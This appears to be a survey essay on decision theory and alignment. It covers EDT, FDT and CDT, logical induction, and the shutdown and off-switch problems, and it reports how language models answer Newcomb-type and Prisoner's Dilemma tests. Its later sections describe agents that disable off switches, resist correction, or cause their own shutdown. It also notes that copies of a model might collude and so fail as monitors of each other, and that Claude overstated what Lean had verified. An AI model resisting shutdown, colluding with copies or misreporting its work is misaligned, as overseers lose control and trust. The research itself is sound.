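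EDT and FDT recommend different actions when a choice is correlated with an outcome but nobody is predicting the choice. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking itself is harmless and worth 1,000, while avoiding cancer is worth 1,000,000. Suppose for simplicity that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. EDT then assigns smoking an expected value of 11,000 and refraining 990,000, the same numbers as in Newcomb's problem, so it recommends refraining. But a lesion contains no model of anyone's decision, so under FDT, as under CDT, the agent smokes and gains 1,000 whether or not she gets cancer.

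Some defenders of EDT reply that a person who already feels the craving learns nothing more about her lesion by lighting a cigarette. Soares and Fallenstein offer a case in which this defence is meant to fail. A stock-trading AI assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the AI's behaviour perfectly. If either the scandal is real or the AI will pay, but not both, he sends it a letter that asks for $100 million and explains all this.

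When an EDT agent reads the letter, it pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. Its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. An agent that refuses gets the letter only when the scandal is real, and its expected loss is 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million.

Many philosophers still defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They say the predictor rewards irrational people, and that one could design a problem to reward any foolish rule, such as always choosing the alphabetically first option. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor pays people for what they choose, however they arrive at the choice, and anyone can choose one box. I think this answers the charge of unfairness, but a causal decision theorist can accept it and still point out that, once the boxes are in front of her, taking both always pays $1,000 more.

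FDT doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem, because it needs the same missing concept, an account of *logical counterfactuals*. Imagining that a fixed program gives a different output means imagining that a piece of mathematics is false, and then deciding what else would change. If 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336, for example, it is unclear which other sums would be different. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent should recognise its own algorithm written in another programming language, and what it should conclude about a program that copies it 80% of the time. They reported in 2015 that nobody had a fully satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals, and Demski and Garrabrant still listed them as an open problem in 2019. FDT gives clear answers in Newcomb's problem because the person describing the problem has already stated what depends on what.

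### Does the gap matter for alignment?

Demski and Garrabrant study the problem because it is hard to write down a general procedure that reaches the right answer, even though everything in the problem is known and the answer is obvious. They don't expect future machines to get stuck choosing between banknotes. People take the ten without difficulty, which suggests to Demski and Garrabrant that human decision-making involves something nobody has yet explained.

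Soares and Fallenstein argue, more practically, that we can't rely on a capable AI to repair its own decision theory. They show that a CDT agent would repair only part of it. Suppose the agent is about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Before the copying, the agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy would then cooperate too and the agent would get 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, it won't rewrite itself afterwards, because it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own.

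The same flaw would leave it open to blackmail by anyone who had already obtained its original code. It would see no benefit in committing to refuse, because it would assume the blackmailer's copy might not make the same commitment. So an AI with the right goals could keep making bad choices, and could even resist a correction.

This argument applies to agents that actually follow CDT. Trained systems don't choose by searching for proofs about their own code, and a language model couldn't do so over its billions of weights. Training also gives them something like the experience that the proof-searching agent lacks. If a network sometimes takes the ten and receives more reward for it, training makes that choice more likely without anyone having to define a counterfactual. The five-and-ten problem in its original form is therefore poor evidence that today's systems will fail.

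Newcomb's problem is closer to the situation of AI models, because many copies of one model can run at once and developers can test a copy before deciding what to do with the others. Training on results has the same weakness here as the security guard, because an action that gets good results in a single trial may not get them as a policy that others can predict.

### What language models choose

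In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions, now called DTBench, to test how language models reason about such cases. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, says the benchmark has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, and the other 130 ask about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that models better at the first kind of question tended to favour EDT on the second. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern in recent Claude models. Both scores also rose when the models reasoned more before answering. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, tested 15 models on 64 problems and found that on average they favoured the EDT answer 84% of the time.

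"EDT" may be the wrong name for this preference, since EDT and FDT agree on most of the questions. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT instead, and it chose the FDT answer in 10.

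These answers are weak evidence about what a model would do when something is at stake. In one transcript, Mythos 5 refuses to pay in the scandal problem, but it recognises the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and works out the expected answer, so it may have been reporting what it had read. Another tester found that Fable 5 took both boxes by default, and took only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

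*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten trials per condition. Without being told how similar its partner was, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When told a similarity from 0% to 100%, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity, but never at 100%.

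Some models treated the similarity score as the probability s that the partner would make the same choice. If the partner otherwise does the opposite, the pay-offs given above make cooperating worth 2s and defecting worth s + 3(1 − s), so cooperating is better when s is above 75%. More often, the models assumed that the partner would otherwise defect, whatever they themselves chose. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, which lowers the threshold to 50%.

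Some of this behaviour looks like EDT carried out with ordinary arithmetic. But a consistent decision theory would not easily explain two other findings by Kundu and colleagues. The Gemini and Claude models responded to similarity scores that were pure noise, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

The results matter for safety because companies use AI models to monitor other models, often including copies of themselves. Models inclined towards EDT might cooperate with each other without communicating, which could make them worse at monitoring their own copies. Anthropic gives this as a reason for running its tests. It also cites an argument that reinforcement learning could push models towards CDT, because it favours actions that cause high reward. There is a little evidence for this. After one group trained Kimi K2.6 in situations resembling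 a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, 24 of its answers to the 130 attitude questions moved from EDT to CDT, and only 2 moved the other way.

At least one major developer therefore uses the vocabulary of decision theory to choose what to measure. Neither the tests nor the training required a solution to the five-and-ten problem, and nobody has yet found one for agents in general.

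## Logical induction: probabilities for a reasoner with limited time

An agent that relies on proofs can't judge how likely a claim is until it finds a proof. People can. Many will say there is about a one in ten chance that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, even though a computer could work out the answer. A reasoner that doesn't have time to compute the digit should be able to give the same estimate, but standard probability theory doesn't allow it.

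*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains the difficulty using the example of a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because its input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, in which case looking at the coin would settle the matter. We might also be unsure because the program reports whether a particular digit of π is odd or even, and we haven't worked it out. In that case, only more thinking will help.

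Under the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then, in the logician's sense of "if", 1 + 1 = 2 implies that the digit is a 7, so the reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the same argument requires the reasoner to be certain that it isn't. The only permitted probabilities are therefore 0 and 1, and the reasoner has to compute the digit to find out which is right. The philosopher Ian Hacking and others have proposed relaxing the law until someone proves the implication, but this doesn't determine what probability the reasoner should use in the meantime.

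The usual defence of these laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets, known as a *Dutch book*, that loses money whatever happens. But suppose a reasoner sells a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. Anyone who has computed the digit knows whether to buy it. To be safe from every possible bookmaker, the reasoner would have to know all of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that it be safe from bookmakers with limited computing power.

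### Beliefs as prices

The reasoner publishes a price each day for every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. A slow theorem prover keeps adding theorems to a public list. On day n, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

A *trader* is a program that reads the prices each day and outputs how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. It must be *efficiently computable*, meaning its running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³.

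Let W(Hₙ) be the value of a trader's cash and shares on day n in world W, where a *world* is a way of marking sentences true or false. The trader *exploits* the prices if these values, taken over all days n and all worlds logically compatible with the theorems listed by day n, are bounded below but not above. This means it can gain without limit while risking only a fixed sum. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

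For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents for ever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. Every share is certainly worth $1 from then on, so the trader is $500 ahead by day 1,000 and gains another 50 cents each day after that. The prices therefore fail the test. A trader that makes money only by taking larger and larger risks doesn't count, because there is no limit to what it could lose.

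### A trader that spots a pattern

Now suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though there is no general proof of this, and it runs for a very long time on each input. Each day there is a new sentence, "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". The sentence is easy to write, but the theorem prover can confirm it only by running the program, which takes longer as n grows.

An example with two traders and invented numbers shows how the price adjusts. A sceptic values each sentence at 50 cents and orders 4 × (0.5 − p) shares at price p, where a negative order means selling. The other trader follows the rule that such sentences are always true, so it values them at $1 and orders a × (1 − p) shares, where a grows with its winnings. The two orders cancel when p = (a + 2)/(a + 4).

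| a | Price | Shares the pattern trader buys | Its profit when the program finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 cents | 0.4 | 16 cents |
| 4 | 75 cents | 1.0 | 25 cents |
| 16 | 90 cents | 1.6 | 16 cents |
| 36 | 95 cents | 1.8 | 9 cents |

Each win lets the pattern trader place larger orders without risking more than its original stake, and those orders push up the price. The trader's profit grows at first but then shrinks as the pricing mistake disappears. The sceptic loses the money the pattern trader wins, so it eventually has to trade less, and the price rises further.

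A trader can make money without a view about what is true. If a sentence and its negation each cost 40 cents, the trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of getting $1. Garrabrant and colleagues think this is an important difference from older methods of combining experts, in which each expert has to make predictions.

The logical induction algorithm combines all efficiently computable traders into one weighted mixture, adding more from a list each day. It limits how much each trader can lose and gives smaller weights to those further down the list. It then looks for prices at which the mixture makes almost no money in any world.

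Such prices exist because the rules require a trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. Without that rule, a trader betting on the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" could buy one share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise, and it would profit at every price. If its orders must change gradually from buying to selling, there is some price in between at which it doesn't trade.

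The weights also show why no trader can win for ever and how long a correction might take. The trader in place k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^−(k+b). After weighting, all the other traders together can lose at most $2. So if the mixture never makes more than $1, this trader can never make more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. In fifth place with a $5 budget, its limit is $3,072. If it makes at least 10 cents whenever a price is 10 cents too low, it can profit from at most 30,720 such mistakes. But the most useful trader might be in millionth place, where the limit is a number with about 300,000 digits. This is only an upper bound. Cleverer traders might correct the prices much sooner, but the argument doesn't prove that they will.

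### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted from a method of reasoning about unproven claims. No computable method can have all of them. They designed theirs to have two, computability and safety from exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. Most of their proofs show that some trader could exploit the prices if they lacked the property.

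Every price converges to a limit. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could make 20 cents each time by buying at 40 and selling at 60. The limiting prices obey the ordinary laws of probability, with probability 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence.

That result alone is not very impressive, because a program could achieve it by pricing every sentence at 0 and changing the price to 1 when a proof arrived. Being right before the proof arrives is much harder, and a logical inductor eventually manages it for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down efficiently. Its price for the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. If the nth proof takes 10ⁿ days to find, the price will eventually be close to 1 long before the proof is found, and the gap will keep growing with n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this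 to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproven formulas after checking enough of them.

There may be no efficient way to pick out which distant digits of π are more likely to be 7s. If there is none, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as the digits get more distant, and stays near there until the theorem prover is about to reach the digit. People give the same answer. However, the guarantee covers a long sequence of digits and doesn't determine the price for any particular digit on any particular day.

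Logical inductors are also well calibrated, roughly in the sense that 80% of the claims they give a probability of 80% turn out to be true. This result applies fully only where the share of true sentences settles towards a fixed value. For example, sentences might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where every sentence in a block is true if a hard-to-compute digit of π is even, and false otherwise, with a different digit for each block. A reasoner who can't compute the digits should give each sentence 50%, but a billion in a row may then turn out to be true, and its record will look badly calibrated.

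The market can also price sentences about its own prices. For example, the sentence "this sentence's price on day n is below 80 cents" has a price on day n that approaches 80 cents as n grows. That price gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will be on.

### No deadline for being right

All these guarantees concern the long run, and nobody can compute how long that is. A general rule for computing it would give, for each sentence and each level of confidence below 100%, a day by which the price would reach that level if the sentence was provable. The price of an unprovable sentence never approaches $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. Anyone with the rule could therefore test whether a sentence is provable by waiting for either a proof or a missed deadline, but mathematicians have known since the 1930s that arithmetic has no general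 test for provability.

This limit applies to every logical inductor. The 2016 algorithm is also far too slow to be practical, and users can't direct it to the questions that matter to them. Someone interested in Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, can't make it focus its computation on related sentences. So it doesn't help with the chess program's problem of deciding what to think about next.

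*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no effective estimate of how much computation a task requires. People worried about a powerful AI system would want both.

### Trusting a more capable successor

If an agent builds a successor that reasons better than it does, it can't check all the successor's conclusions in advance, so it needs some general reason to trust them.

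To rely on its successor, an agent that acts only on proofs would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, Löb's theorem rules this out except for statements that the agent can already prove. The agent could build a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor would then need an even weaker successor of its own.

With probabilities, a useful form of trust is possible. Roughly, a logical inductor satisfies

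P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where φ is any sentence in an efficiently written sequence and "later" can be as far off as day 2ⁿ. Suppose it currently gives a conjecture a probability of 20%. If we ask about the cases where it will later be more than 95% confident, it answers that the conjecture is at least about 95% likely in those cases. Its present probability also matches the average of what it expects to think later. So if it sees a 10% chance of ending up at 95%, its probability in the other cases must average about 12%.

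This trust has sensible exceptions. One involves a sentence that is true only if the later self gives it a probability below 50%. If the later self gives it exactly 50%, the sentence is false, and the present self already knows this. The formula holds only for a slightly blurred version of the condition, which avoids such cases.

This was progress because it showed that a reasoner can trust its future conclusions without first proving them or falling into paradox. But the "successor" is the same algorithm after more time, whereas developers deciding whether to trust a new AI system are usually dealing with one trained differently from its predecessor. The result also covers only beliefs, and a successor with accurate beliefs could still have harmful goals. Because the guarantee has no deadline, an agent can't use it to tell whether its trust is justified today.

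An agent deciding whether to build a successor also needs the kind of counterfactual that the five-and-ten agent lacked. Garrabrant and colleagues list this among their open problems. They note that in 1993 a mathematician could have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Now that the theorem has a proof, "1 = 2" is an equally valid consequence in logic. The answer about elliptic curves seems much more sensible, but nobody has a general theory that produces it.

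A project from 2026 treats both human progress and improvements in AI as logical inductors and asks when the humans can justifiably trust the AI. The question is promising, but the project has not yet established a result. The forum post *what comes with cheap math* describes the project and acknowledges its weaknesses. Claude did much of the mathematics and checked it in Lean, but the post's author had not yet read the Lean proofs or even the statements of the theorems. The collaborators had already found several large gaps between what Claude claimed and what Lean had verified. The project's mathematical model also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and does not account for self-fulfilling predictions.

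### From belief to choice

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the idea to agents that make decisions. In one of its examples, an agent chooses between a certain payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. An agent that can't compute the digit, or predict it any better than a coin toss, should take the 0.6.

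Their agent faces a long sequence of decisions, and each time it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also considers a set of *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A rational agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

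Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a certain payment of 0.3 and a payment that depends on a new, distant digit of π. One hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Over 1,000 tests it promises 490 in total and the digits pay about 500, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. The agent may ignore a hypothesis that promises 0.7 for the digit, because the promised total of 700 is well above what the digits pay. The first hypothesis forces the agent's estimate up to at least 0.49. Because the agent isn't allowed to keep overestimating, it has to earn that much, which it can do only by taking the digit. If the certain payment is 0.6 instead, a hypothesis that promises exactly 0.6 for taking it always keeps its promise, and the agent learns to take the certain payment.

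The same conditions deal with a puzzle that no logically omniscient agent can solve. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A, and 0 if it chooses B. If the agent knew it would choose A, it would see that B was worth 1 and choose B instead, but if it knew it would choose B, it would see that B was worth 0 and choose A. An agent that learns from tests finds that B pays 0 every time it chooses B, so it settles on A and expects 0.5.

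This agent never has to say what reward an option it didn't take would have brought, so it avoids the question that the five-and-ten agent got wrong. But like an agent that explores at random, it has to survive its tests. It also considers only the reward from the present decision and ignores the effects on later ones.

When two such agents play each other repeatedly, they can learn to cooperate in each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though neither considers future rounds. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that they can also converge on any other pattern of play that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone.

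Others are working on agents that have to predict each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines an idealised predictor for such settings using an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what the predictor would compute. The predictor's output and the oracle's answers depend on each other, so the proof has to show that a consistent pair exists. The market in logical induction is similarly circular, since its prices and trades depend on each other.

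### Has anyone used it?

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they hoped their theory of logical induction would supply a pattern for practical methods, though they did not intend logical inductors themselves for practical use. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, but its basic scheme of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a similar scheme for logical facts, based on experts that profit from inconsistencies in a shared forecast.

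The theory still interests mathematicians. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. FairBot cannot assign a probability, such as 90%, to the other program's cooperation. Levine suggests logical induction as a precise account of how such a program could do so while still looking for a proof.

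Nobody appears to have built a logical inductor into a working AI system, although a company could have borrowed the idea without saying so. Developers can already train a model to assign probabilities to mathematical claims and test its calibration on claims whose answers they know. They would need a theory mainly for claims that nobody can check, because good calibration on the test questions may not carry over to them. Logical induction describes a reasoner whose probabilities on such claims eventually become trustworthy, but developers can't use it to determine whether a particular trained model is that kind of reasoner, or how long the probabilities would take to become trustworthy.

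## The shutdown problem: an agent that lets itself be switched off

An agent with accurate beliefs can still have a harmful goal, and its developers will then want to switch it off. If it maximises expected utility, it usually has a reason to stop them. Suppose it expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it keeps running and none if someone presses its off button, which it thinks will happen with probability 0.3. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7 units. If disabling the button means achieving 1 unit less, doing so has an expected value of 10 − 1 = 9 units, so the agent disables it.

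An agent doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown because, as Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Even if the agent knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, this doesn't make it accept their corrections, because it judges them by the goal it has. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that such results follow from maximising expected utility and need no unusual ideas about agents.

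The argument applies only to agents that can interfere with the button. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts them with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't know that people could switch it off and couldn't stop them.

### Five requirements and a failed repair

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as correction. Such an agent tolerates being altered or switched off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and keeps these properties when it modifies itself or builds other agents. Shutdown is the simplest kind of correction, so they began there. They wanted a utility function that would make an agent:

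1. shut down when someone presses the button;
2. have no reason to prevent the press;
3. have no reason to cause the press;
4. build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

An obvious idea is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button. In the example above, let this reward be c units, and suppose the agent loses 1 unit if it interferes with the button, whether to cause a press or to prevent one.

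| Reward c | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.2 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 13 | 9 | 19 |

If the agent's reward for being shut down, c, is 4, it disables the button, and if c is 20, it presses the button itself. It leaves the button alone only if c is between about 6.7 and 11.4. If interfering reduces the agent's payoff by 0.1 units instead of 1, that range narrows to about 9.7 to 10.1, so the designers have less room for error with an agent that can interfere easily. An agent that would gain from shutdown but can't reach the button might deliberately do harm so that people press it.

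*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that a system that escaped human control would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. The proposal deliberately gives up the third requirement, on the grounds that the danger of manipulation is not so serious.

Even a well-chosen reward stops working when the agent's prospects change. If it wins a lottery, running becomes worth more than 10 and the agent again has a reason to protect itself. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator, and asked what would happen if the AI were indifferent to the explosion. Soares and colleagues tried a version of his idea that recalculates the reward for every action a. The agent gets its normal utility U_N if nobody presses the button. If someone does, it gets U_S + f(a), where U_S rewards a safe shutdown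 and

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

When someone presses the button, the second term of f(a) cancels the expected value of U_S, leaving E[U_N | not pressed; a]. The agent therefore expects the same utility from an action whether or not anyone presses the button. It shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press.

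But this also makes the agent plan as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery, and leaving out the stop command would save 0.01 units of normal work. If someone then pressed the button, the machines would keep running, a loss of 1,000 units under U_S. The correction f(a) rises by 1,000.01 to keep the two cases equal, so the agent leaves out the command, which violates the fourth requirement.

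The agent can also have a reason to press the button. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 units for heads and nothing for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely.

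Soares and colleagues compare this to the way evidential decision theory can recommend arranging to receive good news. They suggest counterfactual reasoning might fix it, which would require the same kind of concept the five-and-ten agent lacked. They think the machinery problem is harder, because the compensation that causes it also makes the agent indifferent.

"Corrigibility", a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, ends without a solution to the shutdown problem and leaves open exactly what a solution should require. An agent told to keep its machines stoppable above all else might use all its resources checking them repeatedly. It's also hard to define a safe shutdown, since a crane that stops immediately could endanger the people below it.

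### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changed the problem by making the agent unsure of its own utility function. The robot wants whatever is good for a particular human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which has a utility of 0; or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

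Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5. A perfectly rational human would allow the plan if it was good and switch the robot off if it was bad, so waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, because it can learn about the plan from the human's decision. This is closely related to Good's theorem on the value of free evidence. If the robot were certain that the plan was worth +10, it would gain nothing by waiting.

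Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision one time in five. Waiting is worth

0.9 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × (−5) = 7.1,

so the robot does better by acting at once. In general, with an error rate of e, waiting is worth 9 − 9.5e, and it stops being worthwhile once the human errs more than about one time in nineteen.

The kind of mistake the human makes matters too. If she lets through one bad plan in five but never blocks a good one, waiting is worth 8.9 and the robot still defers. If she catches every bad plan but blocks one good plan in five, waiting is worth only 7.2.

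So a robot's willingness to be switched off depends on its model of human bounded rationality. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the human allows a plan worth U is

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. In our example, waiting is worth about 8.9 if β is 2 and about 7.8 if β is 5. If the true value is 2 but the robot believes it is 5, it will override someone it should have listened to.

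Sometimes it's right for a machine to override people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that underestimates adults would deny them one too.

Later papers generalise the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a human with bounded rationality who sends the AI information about her preferences. They again find that the AI leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) consider an agent facing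 an adversary and work out what it must believe about human rationality to stay corrigible. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each know things the other doesn't, and giving either of them more information can make the AI defer more or less.

A designer could encourage deference by making the robot less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes it less valuable to its user, and that this loss grows with the number of available actions. They also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, use that source to learn about her preferences, and then decide for itself.

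The assumption that the robot wants what is good for the human is also a large one. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that aims to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction and is uncertain only about how to do so. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist if people tried to switch it off to stop it drugging them. Uncertainty therefore helps only if the possibilities the agent considers include what people really want.

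### Thornley's three theorems

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, asks which properties of an agent's preferences cause the trouble. In his basic set-up, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. His theorems cover more kinds of agent than expected-utility maximisers. In rough form:

- *First Theorem*: an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause a press.
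- *Second Theorem*: an agent that discriminates between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- *Third Theorem*: an agent patient enough to be useful will pay costs now to influence the button later, and a more patient agent will pay more.

As a simple case of the third, suppose that preventing someone from pressing the shutdown button ten steps from now will be worth 10 units at that time. An agent that values each step 99% as much as the one before would give up to about 9 units today to prevent it. An agent that values each step half as much as the one before would give up only about 0.01 units, but it would also be useless for any long project.

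The theorems have conditions, and an agent that is certain to leave the button alone must violate at least one of them. Thornley therefore proposes checking, for each condition, whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether violating it would keep the agent shutdownable. On a first look, he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes. This is a modest but practical use of theory, since designers can use the theorems to decide what to investigate before anyone has a design.

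Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the First Theorem shows much about catastrophe. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up, but it drops them when told to. An AI could likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request would be evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human wishes would also not want to disobey. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the effects of doing so.

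This is a good objection to the claim that every competent agent will resist shutdown. It's less reassuring to developers who want an off switch in case the agent hasn't learned to care about human wishes. Thorstad answers that an agent can be imperfectly aligned and still care enough about people not to cause a catastrophe after they have urgently told it to stop. He thinks anyone who expects an agent to be more indifferent than that needs to argue for it.

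Thorstad also criticises a theorem from Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), which concerns an agent in a situation it didn't meet in training. The theorem starts with any reward function that fits the training and favours shutdown. If the reward for being off is swapped with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to, the new function favours staying on, provided the agent is patient enough. With ten such states, each function that favours shutdown has ten counterparts that favour staying on. Thorstad objects that this makes shutdown unlikely only if training is equally likely to produce all of these functions, whereas real models apply what they learned to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one.

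*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It argues that how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values is little evidence of how it will actually behave. Taylor's assumption of random goals has the same weakness.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

The theorems by Thornley, Soares and Turner all assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley proposes training agents that violate this assumption. A *trajectory* is the sequence of events up to shutdown. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length, such as good and bad work delivered in an hour, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

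The agent's lack of preference between short and long trajectories has to be a *preferential gap*, meaning one that can survive a small improvement to one of the options. People often have such gaps. Someone who can't choose between two careers may still be unable to choose after one employer adds £10 to the salary. Ordinary indifference wouldn't work for the agent. Suppose it prefers one short trajectory, A, to another, B, and L is a long trajectory. If it were indifferent between A and L, and between L and B, consistency would require it to be indifferent between A and B, even though it prefers A.

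Thornley argues that, given some further conditions, an agent like this will be *neutral*, meaning that it never gives anything up to make an earlier or later shutdown more likely. Suppose an AI has a 65% chance of an early shutdown and a 35% chance of a late one, and its work will score 3 if the shutdown is early and 9 if it is late. It could spend time writing a script that changes the chances to 25% and 75%, but its work would then score only 1 or 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent maximising its expected score would write it. A neutral agent wouldn't, because its work would be worse whether the shutdown came early or late.

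To train such agents, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, put an agent through the same situation many times and reduce its reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. On attempt i, the reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m).

Here a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, c is the agent's score, and m is the best possible score for that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the short one first gets 0.95 times the usual reward for choosing it again and 1.05 times for switching. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to pick a length at random and then get the highest score it can for that length.

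Thornley et al. first tried this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, using simple agents that had no neural network and learned to navigate only one grid. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids, where agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown, then tested them on 200 new grids. They scored how randomly the agents chose between two lengths, from 0 for always choosing the same length to 1 for choosing each half the time.

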